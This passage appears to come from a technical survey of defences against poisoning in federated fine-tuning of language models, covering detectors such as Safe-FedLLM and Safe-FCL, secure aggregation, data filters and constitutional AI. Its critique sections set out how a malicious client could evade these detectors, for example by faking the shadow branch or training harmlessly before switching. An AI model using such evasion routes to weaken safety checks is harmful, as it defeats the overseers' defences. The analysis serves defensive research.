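In the earlier tax-law example, the part of the attacker's update that weakens refusals was only 2 units long, while an honest client's update was 3 units from the others because of its subject matter. A rule based on distance therefore flags the honest client. A classifier trained with labels can learn which part of an update weakens refusals and score only that part, which gives the honest clients 0 and the attacker 2.

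Timing may also contribute to the disagreement. Ye and colleagues compared updates in round 100, at the end of training, while Tao and colleagues found that detection becomes less precise as training goes on. Tao and colleagues didn't repeat the unlabelled comparison on their own updates, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from labels and how much from timing.

Tao and colleagues also present a plot in which the two kinds of update form separate groups, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They made it partly with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the view that best separates the groups. When there are far more parameters than examples, a view that separates them nearly always exists, even if the labels are random. A better test is how well the classifier does on updates from a new federation.

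### How Safe-FedLLM scores an update

Tao and colleagues call their method Safe-FedLLM. Before federated training begins, they simulate local training with harmless and harmful data and use the resulting updates to train the classifier, which they call a probe. The probe then stays fixed.

The probe uses only a small part of each update. At each local training step $t$, the method records how far LoRA's matrix $B$ has moved since local training began:

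$$\Delta B_{0,t} = B_t - B_0.$$

It does this only for the model's first layer, joins the numbers into one vector $x$, and divides $x$ by its norm to get $\tilde{x}$, so that only the direction of the change counts. Llama3.1-8B has 3.41 million trainable parameters in these experiments, which matches rank-8 updates to two matrices in each of its 32 layers. If that is the setup, the vector has 40,960 entries, about 1.2 per cent of what a client sends.

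The probe itself is a logistic regression:

$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight from $a$, adds the results and a constant $c$, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An update with a score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

Tao and colleagues turn these scores into a trust weight $w$ for each client in three alternative ways.

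The *step-level* version scores each of a client's ten local steps and counts the benign and malicious ones. The client's weight is the benign share of all its counts so far, with older counts reduced by 5 per cent each time it takes part. Ignoring any starting values, a client with eight malicious steps out of ten in its first round gets a weight of 0.2. If all ten steps are malicious the next time, its weight falls to about 0.10.

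The *client-level* version scores only the final update, the one that enters the average. It converts the score into a weight and averages that weight over the rounds the client has joined. Tao and colleagues' conversion formula is lenient. A client with a score of 0.5 keeps a weight of 0.63, and even a client with the maximum score of 1 keeps 0.13.

In the *shadow-level* version, each client trains a second set of LoRA matrices that never enters the shared model. This shadow branch exists only to produce updates for the probe, and it doesn't follow the shared model as that changes. If the probe classes a share $\rho$ of its steps as malicious, the client's weight is

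$$w = (1 - \rho)^7.$$

One malicious step out of ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and three cut it to 0.08.

The server then combines the updates much as in FedAvg, except that it multiplies each client's number of examples $n_i$ by its trust weight. In Tao and colleagues' notation, the new model is

$$W^{(r+1)} = W^{(r)} + \sum_{i \in S_r} \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_{j \in S_r} n_j w_j}\,\Delta W_i.$$

Suppose three clients hold 500 examples each, and the suspected client has a weight of 0.13 while the other two have a weight of 1. The suspect's share of the average falls from a third to about 6 per cent.

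A weakness of the formula is that it rescales the weights to add up to one, so if all three clients had a weight of 0.01, each would still supply a third of the average. The server therefore skips any round in which the average weight is below 0.2 and keeps the previous model.

### Results with three malicious clients out of ten

The table gives judge scores on AdvBench when 30 per cent of clients are malicious. In each row, the "best robust rule" is the highest-scoring of the robust aggregation rules that Tao and colleagues tested.

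| Model | Honest and harmful data | No attack | FedAvg | Best robust rule | Step | Client | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 75.77 | 14.81 | 20.58 | 76.35 | 65.96 | 77.12 |
| | WildChat, BeaverTails | 53.85 | 7.88 | 7.69 | 52.50 | 54.81 | 51.35 |
| | LMSYS-Chat, machine-written | 75.77 | 12.31 | 15.38 | 74.42 | 78.08 | 79.04 |
| | WildChat, machine-written | 52.69 | 5.77 | 5.96 | 52.50 | 55.77 | 51.35 |
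| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 96.15 | 44.23 | 60.96 | 58.46 | 56.73 | 96.92 |
| | WildChat, BeaverTails | 95.00 | 37.69 | 60.96 | 72.12 | 75.77 | 95.96 |
| | LMSYS-Chat, machine-written | 96.73 | 31.35 | 60.58 | 92.12 | 73.27 | 96.35 |
| | WildChat, machine-written | 95.77 | 26.35 | 56.15 | 95.38 | 95.77 | 96.35 |

On Llama, all three versions undo most or all of the attack. Newer robust rules undo far less of it. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, FLAME reached 18.46 and LASA reached 16.73. FLAME groups updates, limits their size and adds noise, while LASA filters each layer separately.

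On Qwen, only the shadow-level version is reliable. In the first Qwen row, the step-level and client-level versions did slightly worse than FoolsGold, an aggregation rule from 2018 that needs no labelled updates. Tao and colleagues write that their method "consistently improves safety" on both models, which is true compared with FedAvg but not always compared with the older rules.

Helpfulness mostly held steady. In the first Llama row, the shadow-level version scored 3.20 on first-turn MT-Bench, compared with 3.18 for FedAvg under attack. The step-level version did worse in the second row, scoring 3.02 compared with 3.95 for FedAvg.

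When half the clients were malicious, the shadow-level version still scored 75.38 with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, but with WildChat it fell to 41.54, about 12 points below the score without an attack. The probe caught over 99 per cent of malicious steps and raised no false alarms, so missed attackers don't obviously explain the drop. One possible reason is that excluding half the clients leaves fewer honest updates. With five attackers among ten clients, about 8 per cent of draws contain only attackers, so the server must skip those rounds, and in many others a single honest client supplies the whole update.

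Another possibility is that detection got worse later in training. With 30 per cent malicious clients, the client-level version caught every malicious update but wrongly flagged between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent of the honest ones. The shadow-level version made no mistakes. These percentages fit a total of 60 client updates, or 600 steps, which is what three clients per round produce in 20 rounds. They therefore probably describe only the first fifth of training.

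The method increased training time by only 3.2 per cent, from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The step-level and client-level versions need no extra memory, but the shadow-level version doubles it from 20.62 to 41.24 gigabytes, which is more than most consumer graphics cards have. The exact doubling suggests that the shadow branch runs on its own copy of the frozen model. A client could save memory by training the two branches one after the other, but that would take about twice as long.

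### What the detector takes for granted

Safe-FedLLM works if several assumptions hold, and Tao and colleagues test only one of them directly.

| Assumption | How Tao and colleagues deal with it |
|---|---|
| LoRA starts from the same random values as in the probe's training | List it as a limitation and don't test other values |
| The probe was trained for this base model | Use a separate probe for each model and don't test transfer |
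| Updates look the same throughout training | Test it and find that precision falls |
| Real attacks resemble those in the probe's training data | Use different examples from the same datasets |
| Clients run the shadow branch honestly | Neither test it nor list it as a limitation |

The starting values matter because the gradient for LoRA's matrix $B$ is $GA^\top$, where $G$ is the gradient of the loss for the full matrix. $A$ starts out random, so the same training text changes $B$ differently depending on the values in $A$. A probe trained with one $A$ would therefore test for the wrong pattern with another. A new federation can fairly easily use the same starting values as the probe, because the server sends them out anyway. This is harder if the federation continues from LoRA matrices that someone else has trained.

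Since $A$ also changes during training, the same reasoning may explain part of the drift. Tao and colleagues found that the precision of the step-level and client-level versions declines steadily over the rounds, so they stop updating the trust weights after round 20. An attacker could exploit this by training on harmless data for 20 rounds to earn a high weight, then switching to harmful data for the remaining 80. Freezing the weights also suits small federations better than large ones. If the server draws three of 100 clients per round, each client has a 54 per cent chance of not being drawn in the first 20 rounds, so about half the clients would have no score when the weights freeze.

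A more basic problem is that the probe was tested on clients whose examples, though new, came from the same sources as its training data: LMSYS-Chat, WildChat, BeaverTails and the machine-written data. It may therefore have partly learned the style of these datasets rather than how to recognise harmful training. Training it on BeaverTails and testing it on the machine-written attacks would help to show whether it did, but Tao and colleagues report no such test. They also do not test it on honest clients with very different text, such as medical records, which the probe might wrongly classify as malicious.

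An attacker could also try to fool the probe. Its design is public and it uses only the first layer, so a malicious client could send a harmless-looking change to that layer and put the harmful changes in the others. These experiments don't show whether that would work, but it may well, because research on centralised training has traced lost refusals to a model's last layers.

The shadow branch is even easier to fool, because the client being checked runs it. In Tao and colleagues' simulations, malicious clients train both branches on their harmful data. A real attacker could train the shadow branch on recipes and the real one on instructions for making weapons. The server would then see no sign of harm and give the attacker's update full weight. The step-level version has a milder form of this problem, because it relies on clients to report the intermediate steps of their local training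 truthfully. Only the client-level version checks the exact update that goes into the average, but on Qwen it performed much worse than the shadow-level version in three of four cases. The most accurate version therefore requires the most trust in clients, which is a serious drawback in a defence against malicious clients.

### Retraining the detector as the data change

When a federation trains for years, the kind of data it trains on will change. *Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) simulates a federation that trains on a series of subjects in turn, and retrains the detector for each. It also retests all three versions of Safe-FedLLM, providing a useful outside check on that method.

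The experiments used Llama3.1-8B with ten clients, three of them malicious, and 100 rounds per subject. The subjects were physical safety, privacy, deception and digital security, with discrimination held back for a final test. The honest clients' data included harmful requests with safe answers. This makes the detector's task harder and more realistic, because the detector can't succeed just by recognising dangerous topics.

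Retraining a detector on a new subject can make it forget the old ones. To limit this, Ma and colleagues identify the directions that mattered most for earlier subjects and store them in a matrix $U$. If retraining would change a layer's weights by $D$, the detector instead changes by

$$D - (DU)U^\top,$$

which removes the part of the change that lies along those directions.

Ma and colleagues also adjust each part of a client's update separately. A client gets a safety score $s$ by the same kind of formula as in the shadow-level version. The server then compares each pair of LoRA matrices with its own past changes, calculates how unusual the new change is ($d$), and multiplies the change by

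$$g = e^{-\lambda(1-s)d},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strict the rule is. If $s = 1$, then $g = 1$ however unusual the change, so a trusted client can still teach the model something new. For a suspect client, the most unusual parts shrink the most.

The table shows the average judge score on all the subjects covered so far:

| Method | After physical safety | After privacy | After deception | After digital security |
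|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 41.26 | 59.44 | 42.89 | 52.62 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 85.31 | 93.48 | 53.14 | 93.65 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 57.58 | 71.68 | 47.48 | 74.94 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 48.25 | 95.11 | 83.37 | 95.34 |
| Safe-FCL | 92.31 | 96.62 | 87.57 | 95.98 |

Safe-FCL finishes only 0.64 points ahead of the shadow-level version, or 0.41 points by the rule score. If each subject has 429 test questions, which is consistent with the percentages, these leads amount to 11 and 7 answers out of 1,716. Ma and colleagues give one figure per setting with no measure of chance variation, so the final lead may be due to chance. The leads after the first and third subjects are larger and more convincing.

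After the first subject, the shadow-level version of Safe-FedLLM was only 7 points better than plain averaging, and its detector was right just 75.3 per cent of the time. When Ma and colleagues put digital security first instead, the same version scored 96.04 after that subject, level with Safe-FCL. Its near-perfect detection in Tao and colleagues' experiments evidently depended on what the clients were training on. Ma and colleagues had a reason to want Safe-FedLLM to do badly, but its good result in the other order suggests that they didn't simply run it badly.

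Safe-FCL also offers some evidence that a detector can recognise unfamiliar attacks. Its detector was right 96.6 per cent of the time on discrimination, a topic held back from its training, compared with 77.2 per cent for the shadow-level detector and 91.7 per cent for the client-level one. However, the harmful examples had the same form as before and came from the same pool of datasets, so the test covered a new topic but not a new kind of attack.

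Safe-FCL was less successful at preventing forgetting. By the end of the original sequence, its accuracy on earlier subjects had dropped by 6.5 points on average, compared with 1.1 for the shadow-level version, although its overall accuracy was still about 2 points higher.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested attackers who adapt to the defence or work together. Adapting might not be difficult, because their detector, like the shadow branch, scores local training that is separate from the update the client contributes. A client that fakes this training gets a safety score of 1, which, by the formula for $g$, also switches off the check on the individual parts of its update.

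### Doing without labelled attacks

Both detectors need examples of malicious updates in advance. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work without them. The server examines only the normalisation layers, small sets of parameters that rescale the signals inside the model. It compares each client's change in these layers with the median of the latest changes from all the clients it has seen. It then uses a statistical model to decide whether the current clients form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group closer to the median.

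The experiments used 200 clients that trained small models from scratch. The attackers replaced the correct next words in their training text with wrong ones. When 40 per cent of clients were malicious, models trained with FedLNS predicted new text better than those trained with six competing methods, for all three types of model.

The result may not apply to refusals. Wrong words contradict what honest clients teach, whereas a harmful answer is normal, fluent text. A federation that trains only LoRA matrices also leaves the normalisation layers frozen, so those layers have no changes to examine. Li and colleagues also exclude attackers who imitate honest changes or register many false identities.

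Other defences go beyond comparing the current updates with each other. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own trusted data and gives more weight to client updates that agree with the result. The server could include refusals in that data, but an attacker's update might still agree closely, because the trusted data and the attacker's data both teach the model to write detailed answers. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier rounds and looks for persistent deviations, so it may miss a client that has trained on harmful text from the start and whose updates are therefore predictable. FLCert divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group and combines the models' predictions. This limits how many models one attacker can affect, but the federation then has to train and run several language models instead of one.

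### Privacy protection hides the evidence

All these methods except FLCert require the server to see individual clients' updates, which the strongest privacy protections prevent. Safe-FedLLM's probe works because an update reveals what kind of text a client has trained on, and a server could look for more than harmful text. With suitable labelled examples, the server might train a similar probe to tell which clinics treat HIV patients.

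Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three hospitals want to send 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4 for some parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 7 for the first and second hospitals, 3 for the third and first, and 5 for the second and third, the server might receive

$$0.2 + 7 - 3 = 4.2, \qquad 0.4 - 7 + 5 = -1.6, \qquad 2.4 + 3 - 5 = 0.4.$$

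These add up to 3.0, the correct total, but the third hospital's suspicious 2.4 now looks unremarkable. Mia and Amini use homomorphic encryption for the same purpose. The clients encrypt their LoRA updates, the server adds them without decrypting them, and an authorised party decrypts only the result.

The server then can't calculate trust weights, Krum's distances or a median. It could apply a probe to the sum, which might show that a round had pushed the model in a harmful direction but wouldn't show who was responsible. The server could therefore only skip the whole round. In Ye and colleagues' main experiments, that would mean skipping about 71 per cent of rounds, since that many include an attacker. In a federation of many thousands of phones, nearly every round might include one.

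Privacy noise also makes harmful updates harder to detect. In the tax-law example, the attacker's update has a length of about 10 but differs from honest ones by only 2 in the part that matters. To hide a client's whole contribution, the noise in each number has to be comparable to the length of the update, which obscures a difference of 2. Across many clients the noise largely cancels out. Mia and Amini cite a method called DP-DyLoRA that lost less than 2 per cent in performance with a million clients, at a privacy budget of 2 (a lower budget means stricter privacy). But a detector doesn't benefit from this cancelling, because it has to judge one client at a time. The server could avoid the problem by adding the noise itself after checking the updates, but the clients would then have to trust it with their unprotected updates.

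Some schemes are meant to hide clients' updates while still checking them for harm. Mia and Amini describe FedAnil, which uses homomorphic encryption and clustering to resist both malicious clients and attempts to recover data. Its developers built it for ordinary neural networks, not language models. It also groups updates partly by cosine similarity, and Ye and colleagues could not tell attackers from honest clients using that measure.

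A linear probe may be better suited to encrypted updates. Apart from the final conversion to a score between 0 and 1, it only multiplies numbers by known weights and adds the results, which homomorphic encryption allows. The server could compute each client's total under encryption, and whoever holds the key could decrypt that one number instead of the whole update. Alternatively, a client might attach a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would show that its update passes the probe without revealing the update. Dividing each update by its length would complicate both schemes, and neither scheme would make the probe harder to fool. Tao and colleagues test Safe-FedLLM only on updates that the server can read.

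Safety tuning by the server avoids the conflict. When Ye and colleagues applied it after plain averaging and after each of the six robust rules, the judge scores were all between 82.31 and 88.08, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. A federation that hides its updates can therefore still restore refusals, but it can't find out which members attacked it, so they can attack again in the next round of training.

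## Honest clients with harmful data: filtering and constitutional AI

Harmful text in the data of honest clients can damage a model's safety alignment without any attacker, a problem called *unintended poisoning*. Robust aggregation and Safe-FedLLM's detector both work by identifying suspicious clients, which doesn't help if every client holds some harmful text. All the updates then push the model in a similar direction, and excluding a client mostly loses its good data.

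Instruction tuning computes the loss only on the response, so whether a piece of text does damage depends on where it appears in the training example. If a patient sends a hospital an abusive message and a nurse replies calmly, training on the exchange teaches the model to reply calmly. Training does damage when the response itself is harmful, such as when a chatbot's reply in an old log contains instructions for fraud.

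Honest clients can filter their own data before training, and the server can repair the combined model afterwards. Noh and Baek tested both methods.

### Two defences compared

Noh and Baek trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with 20 simulated clients and made 30 per cent of the responses in their data harmful. In the table, the last column converts their rule scores into numbers of answers, using AdvBench's 520 requests:

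| Training | AdvBench rule score | Answers without a stock refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.6 | 2 |
| FedAvg | 72.5 | 143 |
| FedAvg with a filter at each client | 81.2 | 98 |
| FedAvg with constitutional AI on the server | 96.2 | 20 |
| FedAvg with both | 96.3 | 19 |

The filter recovered about a third of the safety the model had lost, and constitutional AI recovered nearly nine tenths. Adding the filter to constitutional AI changed one answer out of 520.

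The harmful text in these experiments was much milder than a bomb recipe. It came from a Korean dataset that Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) describe in *SQuARe*. They gave news headlines to HyperCLOVA, a language model from the Korean company Naver, and had it write sensitive questions with good and bad answers. Crowd workers then labelled each answer as acceptable or non-acceptable. For a typical question, "Should you invest in Samsung?", an acceptable answer points out that share prices are hard to predict, and a non-acceptable one predicts a rise. Answers that take sides on a divisive issue or go against a clear ethical norm are also non-acceptable.

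Surprisingly, such mild material could lower a model's score by 27 points on a test about serious crimes. The filter may also do more to prevent one-sided share tips than its score reflects, since AdvBench can't detect them.

### How the server repairs the model

Constitutional AI is a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 for training a model to be harmless with few human labels. The "constitution" is a list of written principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone break the law. In the first stage, the model corrects itself:

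1. The developer gives the model a harmful request, such as how to pick a neighbour's lock, and the model drafts an answer.
2. The developer shows the model its draft with one of the principles and asks what is wrong with it.
3. The model rewrites the draft to fix the problem, perhaps declining and suggesting a locksmith for people who are locked out of their own home.
4. The developer trains the model on the original request paired with the rewritten answer.

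In a second stage, the model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the developer uses its choices for preference tuning.

Like the safety tuning that Ye and colleagues had the server do after an attack, constitutional AI needs no client data and relies on a damaged model still being able to identify harm when prompted. It would probably help against malicious clients too, since it doesn't depend on why the model became unsafe.

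The main drawback of constitutional AI is the time it takes. A language model writes one token at a time, and here it has to write a draft, a criticism and a revision before training on the example can begin. The next round of client training can undo the repair, so the server has to repeat the process every round if every version it sends out is to be safe. Noh and Baek cut the time per round by 96 per cent, from 80 minutes to 3.2. Over 100 rounds, that reduces the total from about five and a half days to a little over five hours. The server does all of this work, whereas a filter adds work for every client.

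### What the filter catches and what it throws away

Noh and Baek's filter is Llama Guard 3, Meta's language model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, which they fine-tuned for this kind of data. It flagged 73.7 per cent of the harmful examples (its recall), and 56.7 per cent of the examples it flagged were actually harmful (its precision).

Take a client with 1,000 examples, 300 of them harmful. The filter catches

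$$0.737 \times 300 \approx 221$$

of the harmful ones. With a precision of 56.7 per cent, it must have flagged about

$$\frac{221}{0.567} \approx 390$$

examples in total, so it also throws away about 169 acceptable ones. The client is left with 79 harmful and 531 acceptable examples, which makes its data

$$\frac{79}{79 + 531} \approx 13\%$$

harmful instead of 30 per cent. It has given up almost a quarter of its good data to get there.

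The tradeoff is worse for a client with cleaner data. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 examples are harmful and the filter makes mistakes at the same rates. It then catches 37 harmful examples and discards 229 acceptable ones. A hospital with unusual records that nobody else has might reasonably refuse to run such a filter.

These calculations also assume that the filter's 56.7 per cent precision was measured on data in which 30 per cent of the examples were harmful. In SQuARe's own test set, just over half of the answers are non-acceptable, and a filter's precision tends to be higher when more of the data is harmful. If the precision was measured on a similar mix, the same filter would discard about 438 of the 700 acceptable examples here, and 23 per cent of the remaining data would be harmful.

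A filter for data quality wouldn't solve the problem either. In *FedDQC*, by Du, Ye and colleagues, each client scores how well a response matches its instruction to remove noisy examples. A harmful answer that does exactly what the user asked would score well, so the filter would keep it.

### Why the untuned filter caught almost nothing

Without fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 flagged hardly any of the harmful examples, which looks odd for a model that does well in Meta's own tests. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 score of 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter version on English text. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Noh and Baek's figures for the fine-tuned filter work out to an F1 of 0.64.

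The most likely reason is that Meta and the Korean annotators meant different things by "harmful". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 13 categories Meta trained the filter on, including child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, violent crimes and self-harm. The "specialized advice" category might cover a share tip, but no category covers an answer that takes a side on free school meals. SQuARe counts such an answer as non-acceptable. By Meta's definitions, the filter was mostly correct in letting these answers through.

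Language may have added to the problem. SQuARe is in Korean, with English translations for people who don't read it. Mozilla.ai's documentation of *Llama Guard* lists eight languages in which Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to moderate, and Korean isn't one of them. If the filter was applied to the Korean originals, it was working in a language it hadn't been trained to moderate. English text would have removed that difficulty but not the mismatch in definitions.

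Newer filters might do better on both counts. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and has a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe, according to *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a filter for Polish. That category seems close to much of what SQuARe's annotators rejected, but this would need testing.

Disagreement about which answers are acceptable limits how good any filter can be on this dataset. Lee and colleagues found that annotators' agreement on acceptability was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, annotators disagreed on whether an answer arguing for more government spending during a downturn was acceptable, non-acceptable or impossible to decide. A classifier that Lee and colleagues trained was right 74.6 per cent of the time and caught 79.7 per cent of non-acceptable answers, not much more than Noh and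 Baek's filter caught. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous answers for labelling, so ordinary text may be easier to classify.

Noh and Baek also appear to have swapped the dataset's label counts in their description. The training set has 31,073 acceptable and 33,152 non-acceptable answers, but they report the reverse. The error is probably only in the text. If they had also swapped the labels in the experiment, the filter would have removed the good answers, and it would be surprising if that made the model safer.

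### Safe answers that the score may miss

SQuARe's definition of a good answer causes a more serious problem for the AdvBench results. Lee and colleagues wanted answers that are harmless but not evasive, and they give "I cannot answer the question" as an example of what to avoid. Noh and Baek's rule score rewards phrases like this, so even a client with perfectly clean SQuARe data would be teaching the model to drop them.

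If the trained model responds to a request for help with hacking a bank by writing, "Breaking into other people's accounts is a crime and hurts them," the answer is safe, but the rule score would count it as unsafe because it contains no stock refusal. Some of the 143 answers in the table may be like this. Part of constitutional AI's success might then come from restoring the usual phrases. A judge model could distinguish a real loss of safety from a change of style. Without one, the fall from 99.6 to 72.5 is best read as an upper estimate of the damage that phrase matching can detect.

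The model's helpfulness also fell, and the defences didn't fully restore it. The dataset may again be partly responsible. Its answers average 1.2 sentences, and a model that learns to write such short answers will do badly on open-ended questions that need explanation. The answers that remain after the harmful ones are removed are still short, and tuning the model on harmful requests doesn't teach it to give longer answers to other questions.

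### Replacing harmful examples instead of deleting them

*FedDetox* (April 2026) uses the harmful examples for training instead of discarding them. Each client runs a small filter on its own device. When the filter flags an example, the client keeps the request but replaces the harmful answer with a standard refusal. The experiments use preference tuning, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the harmful answer as the rejected one.

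The filter is MobileBERT, a language model with only 25 million parameters. The researchers trained it by *distillation*, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, in this case the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The training set had about 14,000 examples, 40 per cent of them malicious. Because the filter learns what counts as harmful from Llama Guard 3, it would presumably miss most of what SQuARe's annotators objected to.

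Ten simulated clients trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with LoRA for 100 rounds, with two clients taking part in each round. They together held about 16,000 prompts, 40 per cent of which were harmful. The first five rows of the table below give the percentage of requests the model complied with. DAN is a collection of 1,405 prompts that use role-play and similar tricks to get round a model's refusals, and TAP is a program that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. XSTest contains unsafe requests and safe ones that sound dangerous. The last three rows give test scores for truthfulness, general knowledge and school mathematics.

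| Test | Better if | Original model | Harmless data only | Harmful data, no defence | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | lower | 10.8 | – | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| DAN | lower | 83.56 | – | 78.51 | 74.80 |
| TAP | lower | 67.0 | – | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | lower | 24.0 | – | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| XSTest, safe requests | higher | 92.8 | – | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| TruthfulQA | higher | 46.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
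| MMLU | higher | 59.6 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K | higher | 60.7 | 56.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 |

FedDetox returns the model almost to its original performance on AdvBench and on XSTest's unsafe requests. The FedDetox model refused 5.6 per cent of XSTest's safe requests, compared with 7.2 per cent for the original model. This result is especially useful because neither Ye and colleagues nor Li and colleagues checked whether their repaired models refused too much.

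The results for jailbreaks are less impressive. The role-play prompts worked on the original model 84 per cent of the time and on the FedDetox model 75 per cent of the time, so neither model is safe against them. The undefended model did slightly better than the original here, which suggests that this test is a poor measure of the effect of harmful data. TAP used only 100 requests, so the six-point gain over the original model is a difference of six requests.

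FedDetox recovered less than half of the loss in truthfulness. *FedDetox* suggests that harmful data often contain false or deceptive claims, which would explain the loss. A filter for content about weapons, hate and crime would leave many of those claims in the data.

FedDetox also worked on the plain version of the model, which had no safety training to lose. The model complied with 62.8 per cent of AdvBench requests before federated training, 58.7 per cent after training that included harmful data, and 15.8 per cent after training with FedDetox. Harmful data hardly changed this model's compliance and mainly kept it from becoming safer.

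*FedDetox* claims in its abstract that the method keeps safety at a level comparable to centralised baselines, but its tables don't include a centralised run. They compare FedDetox with the original model and with federations that had only harmless data or no defence. These comparisons support the claim that the defence undoes most of the damage from harmful text, but not the claim that federated training is as safe as central training on the same data.

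### Why refusals help more than deletion

In a further test, the clients deleted the flagged examples instead of replacing their answers. The resulting model complied with 25.6 per cent of AdvBench requests, compared with 14.0 per cent after replacement. Deletion undid about a quarter of the damage, and replacement more than four fifths.

Noh and Baek found much the same pattern with a different model and filter. The agreement suggests that a federation should put more effort into teaching the model to refuse than into cleaning data.

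*FedDetox* explains the difference by saying that, with deletion, the model never learns what it should refuse. Another possible cause is that the filter misses some harmful text, which refusals elsewhere in the data can offset but deletion can't. Researchers could find out which matters more by deleting every harmful example according to its true label, which they know because they built the datasets. If the model still became less safe, missed examples couldn't be the reason.

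The filter's mistakes do more harm when a client replaces answers with refusals than when it deletes examples, because the model learns to refuse reasonable questions instead of only losing acceptable examples. At the error rates of Noh and Baek's filter, 169 of the 390 refusals (43 per cent) would be wrong. FedDetox's good score on safe requests suggests that its filter was much more precise on its own data, but a hospital that used it on pharmacists' questions about overdoses could get a very different result.

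The experiments also used data that were 30 or 40 per cent harmful, a share few honest clients are likely to have. At lower shares there is less damage to undo, but there are also fewer examples to turn into refusals. FedDetox had roughly 6,400 harmful prompts at 40 per cent, and would have had 160 at 1 per cent. A small share can still do damage. In the centralised experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, 5 per cent was enough to make nearly all harmful requests succeed.

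It is also doubtful how "unintended" the harmful data in *FedDetox* are. The paper created some of them by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset of human preferences. This swap produces consistently bad answers, as a saboteur might, whereas a careless user's data would contain some bad answers among many good ones on similar topics.

### Whether a phone can run the filter

*FedDetox* justifies its tiny filter by arguing that models like Llama Guard are too large for phones. This is true of the 14.9-gigabyte version with 8 billion parameters, but Fedorov and colleagues at Meta had compressed a version to 440 megabytes by 2024. They removed some of its layers, stored most of its parameters with 4 bits each, and cut its output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 it needs for a verdict.

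On a Motorola Razr phone, this filter took at most 2.5 seconds to start returning a verdict on a conversation. At that speed, checking 1,000 examples would take about 42 minutes, which is practical for a phone charging overnight. Its F1 score on English was 0.904, not far below the large version's 0.939, but it wrongly flagged 8.4 per cent of safe English text, compared with 4.0 per cent for the large version, and 13.5 per cent of safe German text.

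The compressed filter's size is a weak objection in this setting. At two bytes per parameter, the model that FedDetox's clients train takes up about 3 gigabytes, seven times as much as the filter, so a phone that can train the model can run the filter first. MobileBERT would still be faster and use less battery.

### Who decides what is harmful in private messages

Even if a filter for private text is accurate, someone has to decide which messages a model may learn from, and the owners of those messages may disagree. People's messages include dark jokes between nurses, a friend's account of an assault, and arguments about religion and politics.

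The usual reply to the worry about surveillance is that the filter runs on the client's own machine, so nobody at the server reads the messages. This is a good answer as long as the software doesn't also report how many messages it flagged, because a count alone could reveal that someone's inbox is full of threats.

Running the filter locally leaves open who chooses its categories. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's first filter of this kind, explains that a developer needs a list of risks and guidelines on where to draw the line for each, and that no single standard exists. Public standards have appeared since, but their users still make choices. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) bases its categories on a standard from the industry group MLCommons, but leaves out elections and disinformation because that part is still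 unstable. A federation that used this classifier would leave political falsehoods in its training data, perhaps without any member having chosen to.

Keeping the data private also makes the filter's bad decisions harder to discover. If the filter regularly removed messages about sexual health, the shared model would be worse at answering questions about it, and the server's operator couldn't see why. Each client could review what its filter had flagged and restore anything it thought acceptable. A hospital could assign someone to do this, but most phone users wouldn't bother. Allowing clients to restore messages would give a malicious client no new power, because it can already switch the filter off.

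Constitutional AI doesn't require sorting anyone's messages. Its principles are written in ordinary language, so members can read and argue about them before training starts, which is much harder to do with a classifier's parameters. By Noh and Baek's figures, a federation that dropped the filter and kept constitutional AI would get one more unsafe answer across AdvBench's 520 requests. Members who find the filtering of private messages intrusive could therefore leave it out with little loss of safety, at least on obviously harmful requests.

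## Whose preferences the shared model should follow

Members of a federation may agree that their chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb but disagree about how it should discuss religion, politics or dying. One hospital's patients may want a blunt prognosis, while another's may want the chatbot to suggest talking to a priest. How the server combines the members' preferences determines whose wishes the shared model follows. Responsible AI treats this as a matter of fairness.

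### How clients teach a model their preferences

In federated preference tuning, each client holds its own comparisons: a request $x$, the answer $y_w$ that its users preferred and the answer $y_l$ that they rejected. A common way to train on them is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

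Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ sets how much a shift in these probabilities changes the loss. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

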